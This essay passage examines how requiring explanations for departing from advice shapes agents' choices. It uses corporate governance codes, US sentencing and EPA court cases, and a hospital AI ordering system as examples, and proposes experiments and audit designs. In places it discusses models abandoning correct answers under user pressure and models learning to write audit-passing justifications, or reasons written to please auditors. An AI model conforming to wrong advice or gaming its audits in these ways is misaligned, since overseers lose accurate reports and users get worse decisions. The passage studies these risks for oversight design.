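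The main results would be how often models depart from wrong advice and how often they depart from right advice. Refusals to choose need to be counted separately. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), one model, gpt-oss, abandoned 67 of 468 correct answers when a user insisted on a wrong one. It adopted the user's answer in only 19 of those 67 cases and declined to answer in 34.

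Each group would need about 350 cases of wrong advice to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60% in the rate of departures from that advice. If the adviser is wrong one time in five, that means roughly 1,800 decisions per group at each cost level. The decisions should differ, because repeating the same one adds much less information.

The table shows three invented sets of results. Each cell gives the rate of departing from wrong advice, then the rate of departing from right advice.

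| | No duty | Explain departures only | Explain every decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry confirmed | 70% / 20% | 45% / 10% | 69% / 14% |
| Worry refuted | 70% / 20% | 69% / 10% | 70% / 11% |
| Any explanation causes conformity | 70% / 20% | 45% / 10% | 46% / 10% |

The first row would be most convincing if the fall from 70% grew with the burden of explaining and also appeared when the model had the decisive fact. A fall confined to near toss-ups would matter less, because the model loses little by following the advice in those cases. The effect should also be largest there. On moral questions, Huang and Zhang found that a user's opinion moved models about 40 points more when the models' own answers were divided than when they were consistent.

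For the second row, the researchers should decide in advance how small a fall to treat as no fall, perhaps 3 points, and collect enough cases to rule out a larger one. Finding no difference in a small sample would not refute the worry. Somebody would also have to read the explanations, because high rates of departure would not refute it either if the explanations were boilerplate.

Whether the duty did harm would still depend on how often the adviser is right. With the rates in the first row, requiring reasons only for departures would slightly reduce mistakes in the half of the experiment where the adviser is right 80% of the time, and increase them in the other half.

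All of this tests how a finished model responds to instructions, but a biased grader would affect the model during training. A second experiment could train copies of one model under each rule and then test them without any duty to explain. If the copy that had to explain its departures still followed more wrong advice than the others, removing the duty would not fully undo its effect.

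## How can good departures stay cheap while careless ones become costly?

A duty to explain departures does the most harm when it burdens careful and careless agents equally. In the threshold model, every departure carried the same burden of justification, so the duty discouraged good and bad departures alike. A better duty would make departing easy for an agent with specific, checkable reasons and hard for an agent without them. Most of the difficulty is that somebody has to judge whether an agent's reasons meet that standard.

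### Auditing the reasons

Suppose a right decision is again worth V = 10 and writing an explanation subtracts 0.5 from the payoff. Auditors pick one departure in ten at random and impose a penalty of 30 if its reasons are unsupported. Whether the departure worked does not affect the penalty.

A careless departure then has an expected cost of 0.5 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.5. By the earlier threshold formula, the agent makes one only if p, its estimated chance that its own option is right, is above 13.5/20, or 0.675. A well-reasoned departure costs 0.5, so p has to be above only 0.525. An agent that is 60% sure will depart if it has good reasons and follow the advice if it doesn't.

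The agent also gains a motive to look for better reasons. Replacing unsupported reasons with sound ones saves it 3 on average, so it is worth spending up to that much to phone a supplier or look up a recall. The agent may change its mind because of what it finds.

Real auditors make mistakes. If they wrongly fault 5% of sound reasons, a well-reasoned departure costs 0.65 on average and its threshold rises only to about 0.53, but less accurate auditing does much more damage.

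| Unsupported reasons faulted | Sound reasons faulted | Threshold for a careless departure | Threshold for a well-reasoned departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.675 | 0.525 |
| 100% | 5% | 0.675 | 0.533 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.645 | 0.555 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.615 | 0.585 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The auditors in the last row do no better than chance at telling sound reasons from unsupported ones. Their audits therefore have the same effect as a flat justification cost of 2, and the agent gains nothing from being careful. A heavier penalty is a poor remedy. If auditors fault 60% of unsupported reasons and 40% of sound ones, doubling the penalty widens the gap between the thresholds from 0.03 to 0.06 but also raises the threshold for a well-reasoned departure from 0.585 to 0.645.

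Even perfect auditors would not deter every careless departure, because an agent that is 80% sure of itself will depart and risk the penalty. They would also deter some good departures. An experienced buyer may have hunches about suppliers that are right two times in three but that she can't explain. Because an auditor would have nothing to check, she would follow the advice instead.

### What the auditors should look for

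The FRC's March 2026 guidance lists five elements of a good explanation. A company should set out the background, give a convincing rationale for its alternative, consider the risks and describe what it is doing about them, and say whether and when it intends to comply. The explanation should also be understandable and persuasive. The FRC credits Rolls-Royce's explanation for departing from Provision 32 with all five elements and presents it as a model.

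An auditor can check most of these elements. A good entry from the hospital's ordering system might cite the recall notice for the pharmacist's preferred supplier. It would add that the other supplier takes a day longer but the ward has four days' stock, and that the system will switch back when the recall ends. The auditor can look up the notice, count the stock, and later see whether the system switched back.

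Persuasiveness is less useful. It makes sense to ask boards for persuasive explanations because they tend to say too little, but a language model can make almost any choice sound persuasive. An auditor who rewarded persuasiveness would fault fewer unsupported reasons, which moves the duty down the table. It would be better to ask an AI system what evidence would show that its choice was wrong.

The main objection is that companies can treat the five elements as boxes to tick. The FRC itself calls them "a helpful checklist", though it lets companies decide how fully to address each one. There is also little evidence that such guidance works. The FRC issued guidance under the same title in 2021, and explanations were still inconsistent five years later. The 2026 version has hardly been tested yet.

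### Explaining agreement too

If an agent has to explain every decision, following the advice no longer saves it any work, and the threshold goes back to one half. Some governance codes try something like this, called "apply and explain". Companies must apply a set of broad principles and explain how they did so, instead of explaining only the exceptions.

Guy Jubb, a former head of governance at the fund manager Standard Life Investments, wants Britain to switch away from comply or explain, which he once ardently supported. In the Institute of Directors' *From principles to prosperity*, he now thinks that a company departing from any of the UK Code's 41 provisions risks so much anger from shareholders and the media that it has little reason to try. He partly blames a change in share ownership. British insurers and pension funds held 52% of UK listed companies in 1990 and just over 4% in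 2020. Today's big index funds each hold thousands of companies and have limited resources for talking to any of them.

Mauritius switched from "comply or explain" to "apply and explain" under a code that took effect in July 2017. *Exploring The Quality Of Corporate Governance Disclosure* examined 86 annual reports by its listed companies for the financial years 2018–19 and 2019–20. A report earned a point for each of 97 items if the company disclosed the item or explained why it had nothing to disclose. The average score was about 0.59 out of 1 in both years, and the best report scored about four times as high as the worst.

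The reports had many of the same faults as British reports under comply or explain. National Investment Trust said that it had complied with the code, but it also wrote in its annual report that the board had not adopted a charter. Mauritius Development Investment Trust promised a whistle-blowing policy for the next financial year, then repeated the promise a year later. Several companies gave the "sensitivity of information" as their reason for not publishing each director's pay.

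So boilerplate can survive a switch to "apply and explain". The study can't show whether the switch reduced it, because both years it covers came afterwards. Mauritius may also be an unusually hard place for the idea to work. Dominant shareholders there can get information without reading the annual report, so they have little reason to demand a better one. The code also requires an explanation for any material deviation from its guidance, so departing still takes extra writing.

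The usual objection to explaining everything is that it produces too many explanations, and the FRC cut back a similar requirement in 2008 for that reason. An AI system could easily write them all, but somebody would have to find the interesting ones.

### Recording a view before seeing the advice

An easier way to remove the advantage of following advice is to have the agent write down its own choice before it sees the advice. The record then shows every disagreement, including those in which the agent gives way, so the duty to explain can apply to disagreements instead of departures. An agent that started with a different view would have to give its reasons whether it kept that view or dropped it, so following the advice would not save it any writing.

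In the earlier example, the pharmacist and the ordering system disagreed on 34 of every 100 orders, so the system would write 34 explanations instead of 100. Auditors could also see how often it had started with the right supplier and switched to the wrong one, which a log of departures alone wouldn't show.

The main objection to collecting an initial view is that people defend a view once they have committed to it, and so did the model in Ni's experiment when it could see its earlier answer. A developer can avoid this problem with an AI system by collecting its initial view in a separate session and not showing it that view when it decides, which isn't possible with a board of directors.

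Stopping an agent from guessing the advice is harder. If the pharmacist recommends the same supplier nearly every time, the system can record that supplier as its own first choice and avoid having disagreements to explain. Scoring first choices for accuracy would discourage this, but only where somebody eventually learns which supplier was better.

### Reviewers who don't know the advice

People tend to conform when they know what their audience thinks. The hospital can't hide the pharmacist's advice from the system, but it can hide it from the reviewer. The reviewer would see the facts of the order and the system's choice and reasons, and would grade them without knowing which supplier the pharmacist had recommended. The reviewer would then find it hard to excuse a bad order because it followed her advice. Excusing such orders was the more damaging bias in the earlier grader example.

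The drawback is that the pharmacist's advice is good evidence. If she has a 90% record, a reviewer who ignores her advice will misjudge some orders, and many explanations will reveal what she recommended anyway. The hospital could ask the reviewer for one grade before learning the advice and another afterwards, and keep both. The 1989 experiment on unknown audiences supports this design only indirectly, because it could not test whether people reached better conclusions. Its participants also didn't know their audience's views, whereas the ordering system would still know the pharmacist's advice.

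The choice of reviewer also matters. Keay (2014) considers whether a regulatory body should judge companies' explanations instead of shareholders in *Comply or explain in corporate governance codes*. A regulator could spend more time on the explanations than an index fund does. But if it also wrote the code, every board would know that it preferred compliance.

### Comparing reasons with what happened

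Many reasons contain a prediction that someone can check later. If the ordering system predicts that the other supplier will deliver by Thursday, an auditor can check on Friday. A company that says when it will comply also makes a prediction, and anyone who compared the two Mauritian reports would have noticed that the promised whistle-blowing policy was never introduced.

Later checks also build up a record of how good the agent's judgement is. The forecasting tournament suggests that being judged on such a record improves accuracy. But auditors would need the results of about 85 departures to have an 80% chance of telling an agent whose departures are right 65% of the time from one whose departures are right half the time. A busy ordering system might make that many departures in a few months, but a board choosing its chair never will. Being judged on a record may also lead agents to predict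 only what is almost certain to happen.

These checks become harmful if reviewers treat every failed departure as a fault. An agent whose departures are right 80% of the time still fails in one out of five, and fear of blame could stop it from making the other four. Reviewers could instead protect departures that were well reasoned at the time, so that failure leaves the agent no worse off than following bad advice would have. If the burden of writing an explanation is set at 0.5 and the blame penalty at 5, this protection lowers the threshold for a well-reasoned departure from 0.62 to 0.525. A careless departure would still face both the audit and the blame, which would put its threshold at 0.74.

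Kentucky's bail law gives some reason to think that protecting departures would work, if Albright is right that the law shielded judges from blame for visible mistakes. The evidence is only indirect, though, because the law protected judges who followed the advice.

A reviewer who already knows that a medicine arrived late will easily find faults in the reasons for ordering it. Reviewers should therefore grade the reasons before they learn the result. With an AI system, the developer also shouldn't remove failed departures from training altogether, because then nothing would correct an overconfident model. If the developer penalises a wrong order equally whether the system followed advice or departed from it, the system can still learn from the mistake without an extra penalty for departing.

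### Planting wrong advice

None of these checks directly measures how often an agent follows advice it should reject. To find out, the hospital could occasionally send the system a recommendation the hospital knows is wrong, such as buying from a supplier whose product is under recall, and stop any resulting order before it goes out. If the system caught 20 of 50 planted cases, its measured rate of catching bad advice would be 40%, give or take about 14 percentage points.

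Planting bad advice gives a system that knows about the practice reason to trust its adviser less. If one recommendation in twenty is a plant, the pharmacist's apparent accuracy falls from 90% to 85.5%, and the system's chance of being right when they disagree rises from about 21% to 28%. The change is small, and the system should still follow her when it has no other information. The pharmacist also has to agree to the practice, since the bad advice is given in her name.

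The more serious objection is that the tests could train the wrong behavior. If a developer rewarded a system for rejecting planted bad advice and never checked how it treated good advice, the system would reject too much good advice as well. The tests therefore need cases in which the advice is known to be right, and the planted mistakes have to resemble real ones. If all the planted mistakes involve recalls, the system may learn to spot only recalls.

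### Fuller reasons for bigger decisions

A duty that is the same for every decision discourages good departures when little is at stake and does too little to deter careless ones when a lot is. With V = 1, the effort of writing an explanation, set at 0.5, means that an agent with excellent reasons must be 75% sure before it departs. With V = 40, an agent with no good reasons has to be only 54% sure if auditors check one departure in ten. To keep that threshold at 67.5%, they would have to check 45% of departures. It makes sense to ask for a few words, or nothing, on small decisions and to save most of the auditors' time for large ones.

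American sentencing law has a version of this idea. As a student, Brian Gall joined a group selling ecstasy. He left after seven months, finished his degree and started a business. When he pleaded guilty years later, the advisory guidelines recommended 30 to 37 months in prison. The judge gave him 36 months of probation and wrote a detailed memorandum explaining why. An appeals court reversed the sentence because it considered probation a 100% departure, which only extraordinary circumstances could justify.

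In *Gall v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court restored the judge's sentence. It agreed that a major departure needs a more significant justification than a minor one, but it rejected both the demand for extraordinary circumstances and any rigid formula based on percentages. Measured by percentage, probation is a 100% departure whether the guidelines recommend one month or a hundred years, and there is no sensible way to decide what percentage a defendant should get for leaving a conspiracy.

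An AI developer could easily make the same mistake as the appeals court. If the pharmacist recommends two boxes and the system orders four, it has departed from her advice by 100%. If she recommends 1,000 and it orders 1,500, the departure is only 50%, but the second order deserves far more attention. The duty to explain should grow with the harm a departure could cause, and the size of the departure is only a rough guide to that harm.

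The decision also gave some protection to judges who explain themselves well. An appeals court can't reverse a sentence just because it would have chosen a different one. But the duty still slightly favors judges who follow the guidelines, because appeals courts may presume that a sentence within the guidelines is reasonable, though they may not presume that one outside them is unreasonable.

### An agency and its scientists

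The US Clean Air Act sets a similar condition for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which limits air pollution after hearing from an independent scientific committee. The EPA can reject the committee's recommendations, but it must explain why if its rule differs from them in any important respect. Courts then review the explanation, so these cases are some of the best available examples of what separates an adequate reason from an inadequate one.

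In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009), the D.C. Circuit told the EPA to reconsider its annual limit on fine particles because the agency had not adequately explained why it rejected its advisory committee's advice. The committee had recommended 13 to 14 micrograms per cubic metre, but the EPA kept the limit at 15. The committee relied partly on studies in which short-term exposure harmed people in places that already met the annual limit. The EPA did not dispute those findings and said only that it was "more appropriate" to use such studies to set the daily limit.

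The court also refused to consider an argument that the EPA first made in its legal brief, because an agency has to defend a rule with the reasons it gave when it issued the rule. A hospital could apply the same principle to its ordering system and ignore any justification that the system produces only after an auditor asks for one. The principle matters more for an AI system than for an agency, because a language model can produce a new justification immediately and with almost no compute.

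The D.C. Circuit accepted another explanation in *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013). All 23 scientists on the committee's ozone panel had recommended a limit between 0.060 and 0.070 parts per million, but the EPA chose 0.075, arguing that the evidence of harm became less certain at lower levels. The court said that this general appeal to uncertainty would have been unacceptable if the committee had made a scientific finding that 0.070 was likely to harm people. But the committee had never said whether its recommendation rested on such a finding or on a judgement about how cautious to be, and the court deferred to the EPA on questions of caution.

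The D.C. Circuit therefore expected an agency that disputes its advisers' science to give a scientific reason, while one that accepts the science can explain its policy. The court also expected advisers to be precise about the basis of their advice. The pharmacist could likewise add a line to each recommendation to show whether it rests on a fact about the supplier or on her preference for caution. The system could then respond to the actual basis of her advice. One risk is that advisers who want their advice followed will start to present their preferences as facts.

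In the same case, the EPA lost on its separate ozone limit for protecting plants and the wider environment. Nearly all of the panel had wanted a limit that measured exposure over a whole season, but the EPA reused its eight-hour health limit, and the court found the justification inadequate. After the next revision, the court again upheld the health limit and sent the environmental one back, according to ELR's summary of the ruling, *Murray Energy Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2019). Environmental groups had argued that the EPA departed from the committee's advice by averaging exposure over three years, as Legal Planet's *Clearing the Air* (2019) reports.

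These cases suggest that a competent reviewer can tell a specific reason from an empty one even on a technical subject. But the review is slow. The ozone decision came more than five years after the rule. A hospital can't wait that long to find out whether it should have changed suppliers, so such review suits only a few very important decisions.

### When departures should stay expensive

There is a reasonable case for making even well-reasoned departures burdensome when an AI system's judgement is unproven. Auditing reasons does not correct overconfidence, because an overconfident system may have specific, accurate reasons and give them too much weight. Imposing the same burden of justification on every departure does correct it, though crudely. The burden serves as a safeguard until somebody has measured how often the system is right when it disagrees.

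Irreversible actions also call for caution. Suppose a wrong departure would do an extra 20 units of harm that following the advice could never do. With V = 10, the system should then be 75% sure before it departs, even if explaining is no burden. The threshold is high here because a mistake would do real harm, not because explaining is embarrassing or involves paperwork.

But the adviser sometimes recommends the irreversible choice. If the pharmacist advises giving a patient a medicine that may be contaminated, the cautious choice is to depart from the advice and wait. A rule that made all departures harder would push the system towards the more dangerous option. The extra burden should therefore apply to the action that can't be undone, whoever recommended it.

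When departures are difficult, the system makes few of them, which also makes it hard to find out whether it deserves more freedom. It helps to record the system's first choice before the pharmacist's advice arrives. The hospital can compare hundreds of these choices with what happened later, while the system continues to follow the pharmacist, and then make departures easier if the record is good.

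The strongest objection to making departures from advice difficult is that advisers can be wrong, and that other people can gain control of them. According to the law firm Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026), the first Trump administration replaced the members of the EPA's scientific committees wholesale, the Biden administration did so again in 2021, and the second Trump administration did so in 2026. The firm suggests that the seats have become politically contested because courts give the committees' advice so much weight. Its lawyer has written that agreeing with the air committee is both necessary and sufficient for a rule to survive in court. "Necessary" goes too far, since the 0.075 ozone limit survived without that agreement, but making advisers harder to overrule still gives people more reason to control who the advisers are.

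In 2020 the committee split over whether to keep the annual limit on fine particles, by then 12 micrograms, and the EPA kept it. After a new review, the committee agreed unanimously that the limit should be lower, and the EPA chose 9. The committee's change in advice may reflect its new members, newer studies, or both. The EPA later reversed its position and asked the court to strike down the new limit. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the court refused, rejecting the agency's arguments that the rule had exceeded its authority and ignored costs.

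A supplier that wanted more of the hospital's business could do much the same on a smaller scale by influencing the pharmacist instead of the ordering system. The harder it was for the system to depart from the pharmacist's advice, the better this would work. The hospital could limit the danger by making departures easier whenever a second adviser, who has not seen the pharmacist's recommendation, agrees with the system.

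### More reasons than anyone can read

An audit rate of one in ten is realistic for a board or a minister, but not for a busy AI system. Suppose a hospital group's systems depart from advice 10,000 times a day. Checking a tenth of those departures at three minutes each would take 50 hours of work a day. Checking one in a thousand would take half an hour, but the penalty would have to rise from 30 to 3,000 to deter careless departures as strongly.

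A penalty of 3,000 has no obvious meaning for an AI system. A developer can lower a model's reward in training, but a very rare, large penalty may barely change its behavior, or may make it avoid departures altogether. The hospital could instead restrict the system after a failed audit, for instance by requiring a person to approve its next hundred departures. That penalty is easy to understand, but it delays any good departures among the hundred.

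Another AI model could check every departure, which would allow a penalty as low as 3. Expected penalties would be the same as in the original example if the second model were as accurate as the human auditors. If it faulted only 80% of unsupported reasons and wrongly faulted 20% of sound ones, the thresholds would be 0.645 and 0.555. The human auditors could spend their half hour measuring those error rates. They should look hardest for mistakes that both models make, because the second model will approve bad reasons based on those mistakes.

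A predictable auditor will get reasons written to please them. If auditors like to see dates and batch numbers, the system will learn to supply such details, whether or not they affected its choice. Checking facts at their source catches invented details, but not accurate ones that had nothing to do with the choice.

To check whether a cited detail was irrelevant, auditors can run the same decision again without the recall notice, a test no court could apply to an agency. If the system still rejects the pharmacist's supplier, the recall probably wasn't the deciding reason. Auditors would have to repeat the test several times because a model's choices vary from run to run. A system with two good reasons would also still depart after losing one, so a rejection wouldn't prove that the recall was irrelevant.

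Audit results can also mislead once a developer uses them in training. A model that loses reward for failed audits may learn to find better reasons, or it may just learn to write entries that pass, and its results would improve either way. Auditors can tell the difference only if they keep some tests out of training, such as planted recommendations or reruns with a cited fact removed.
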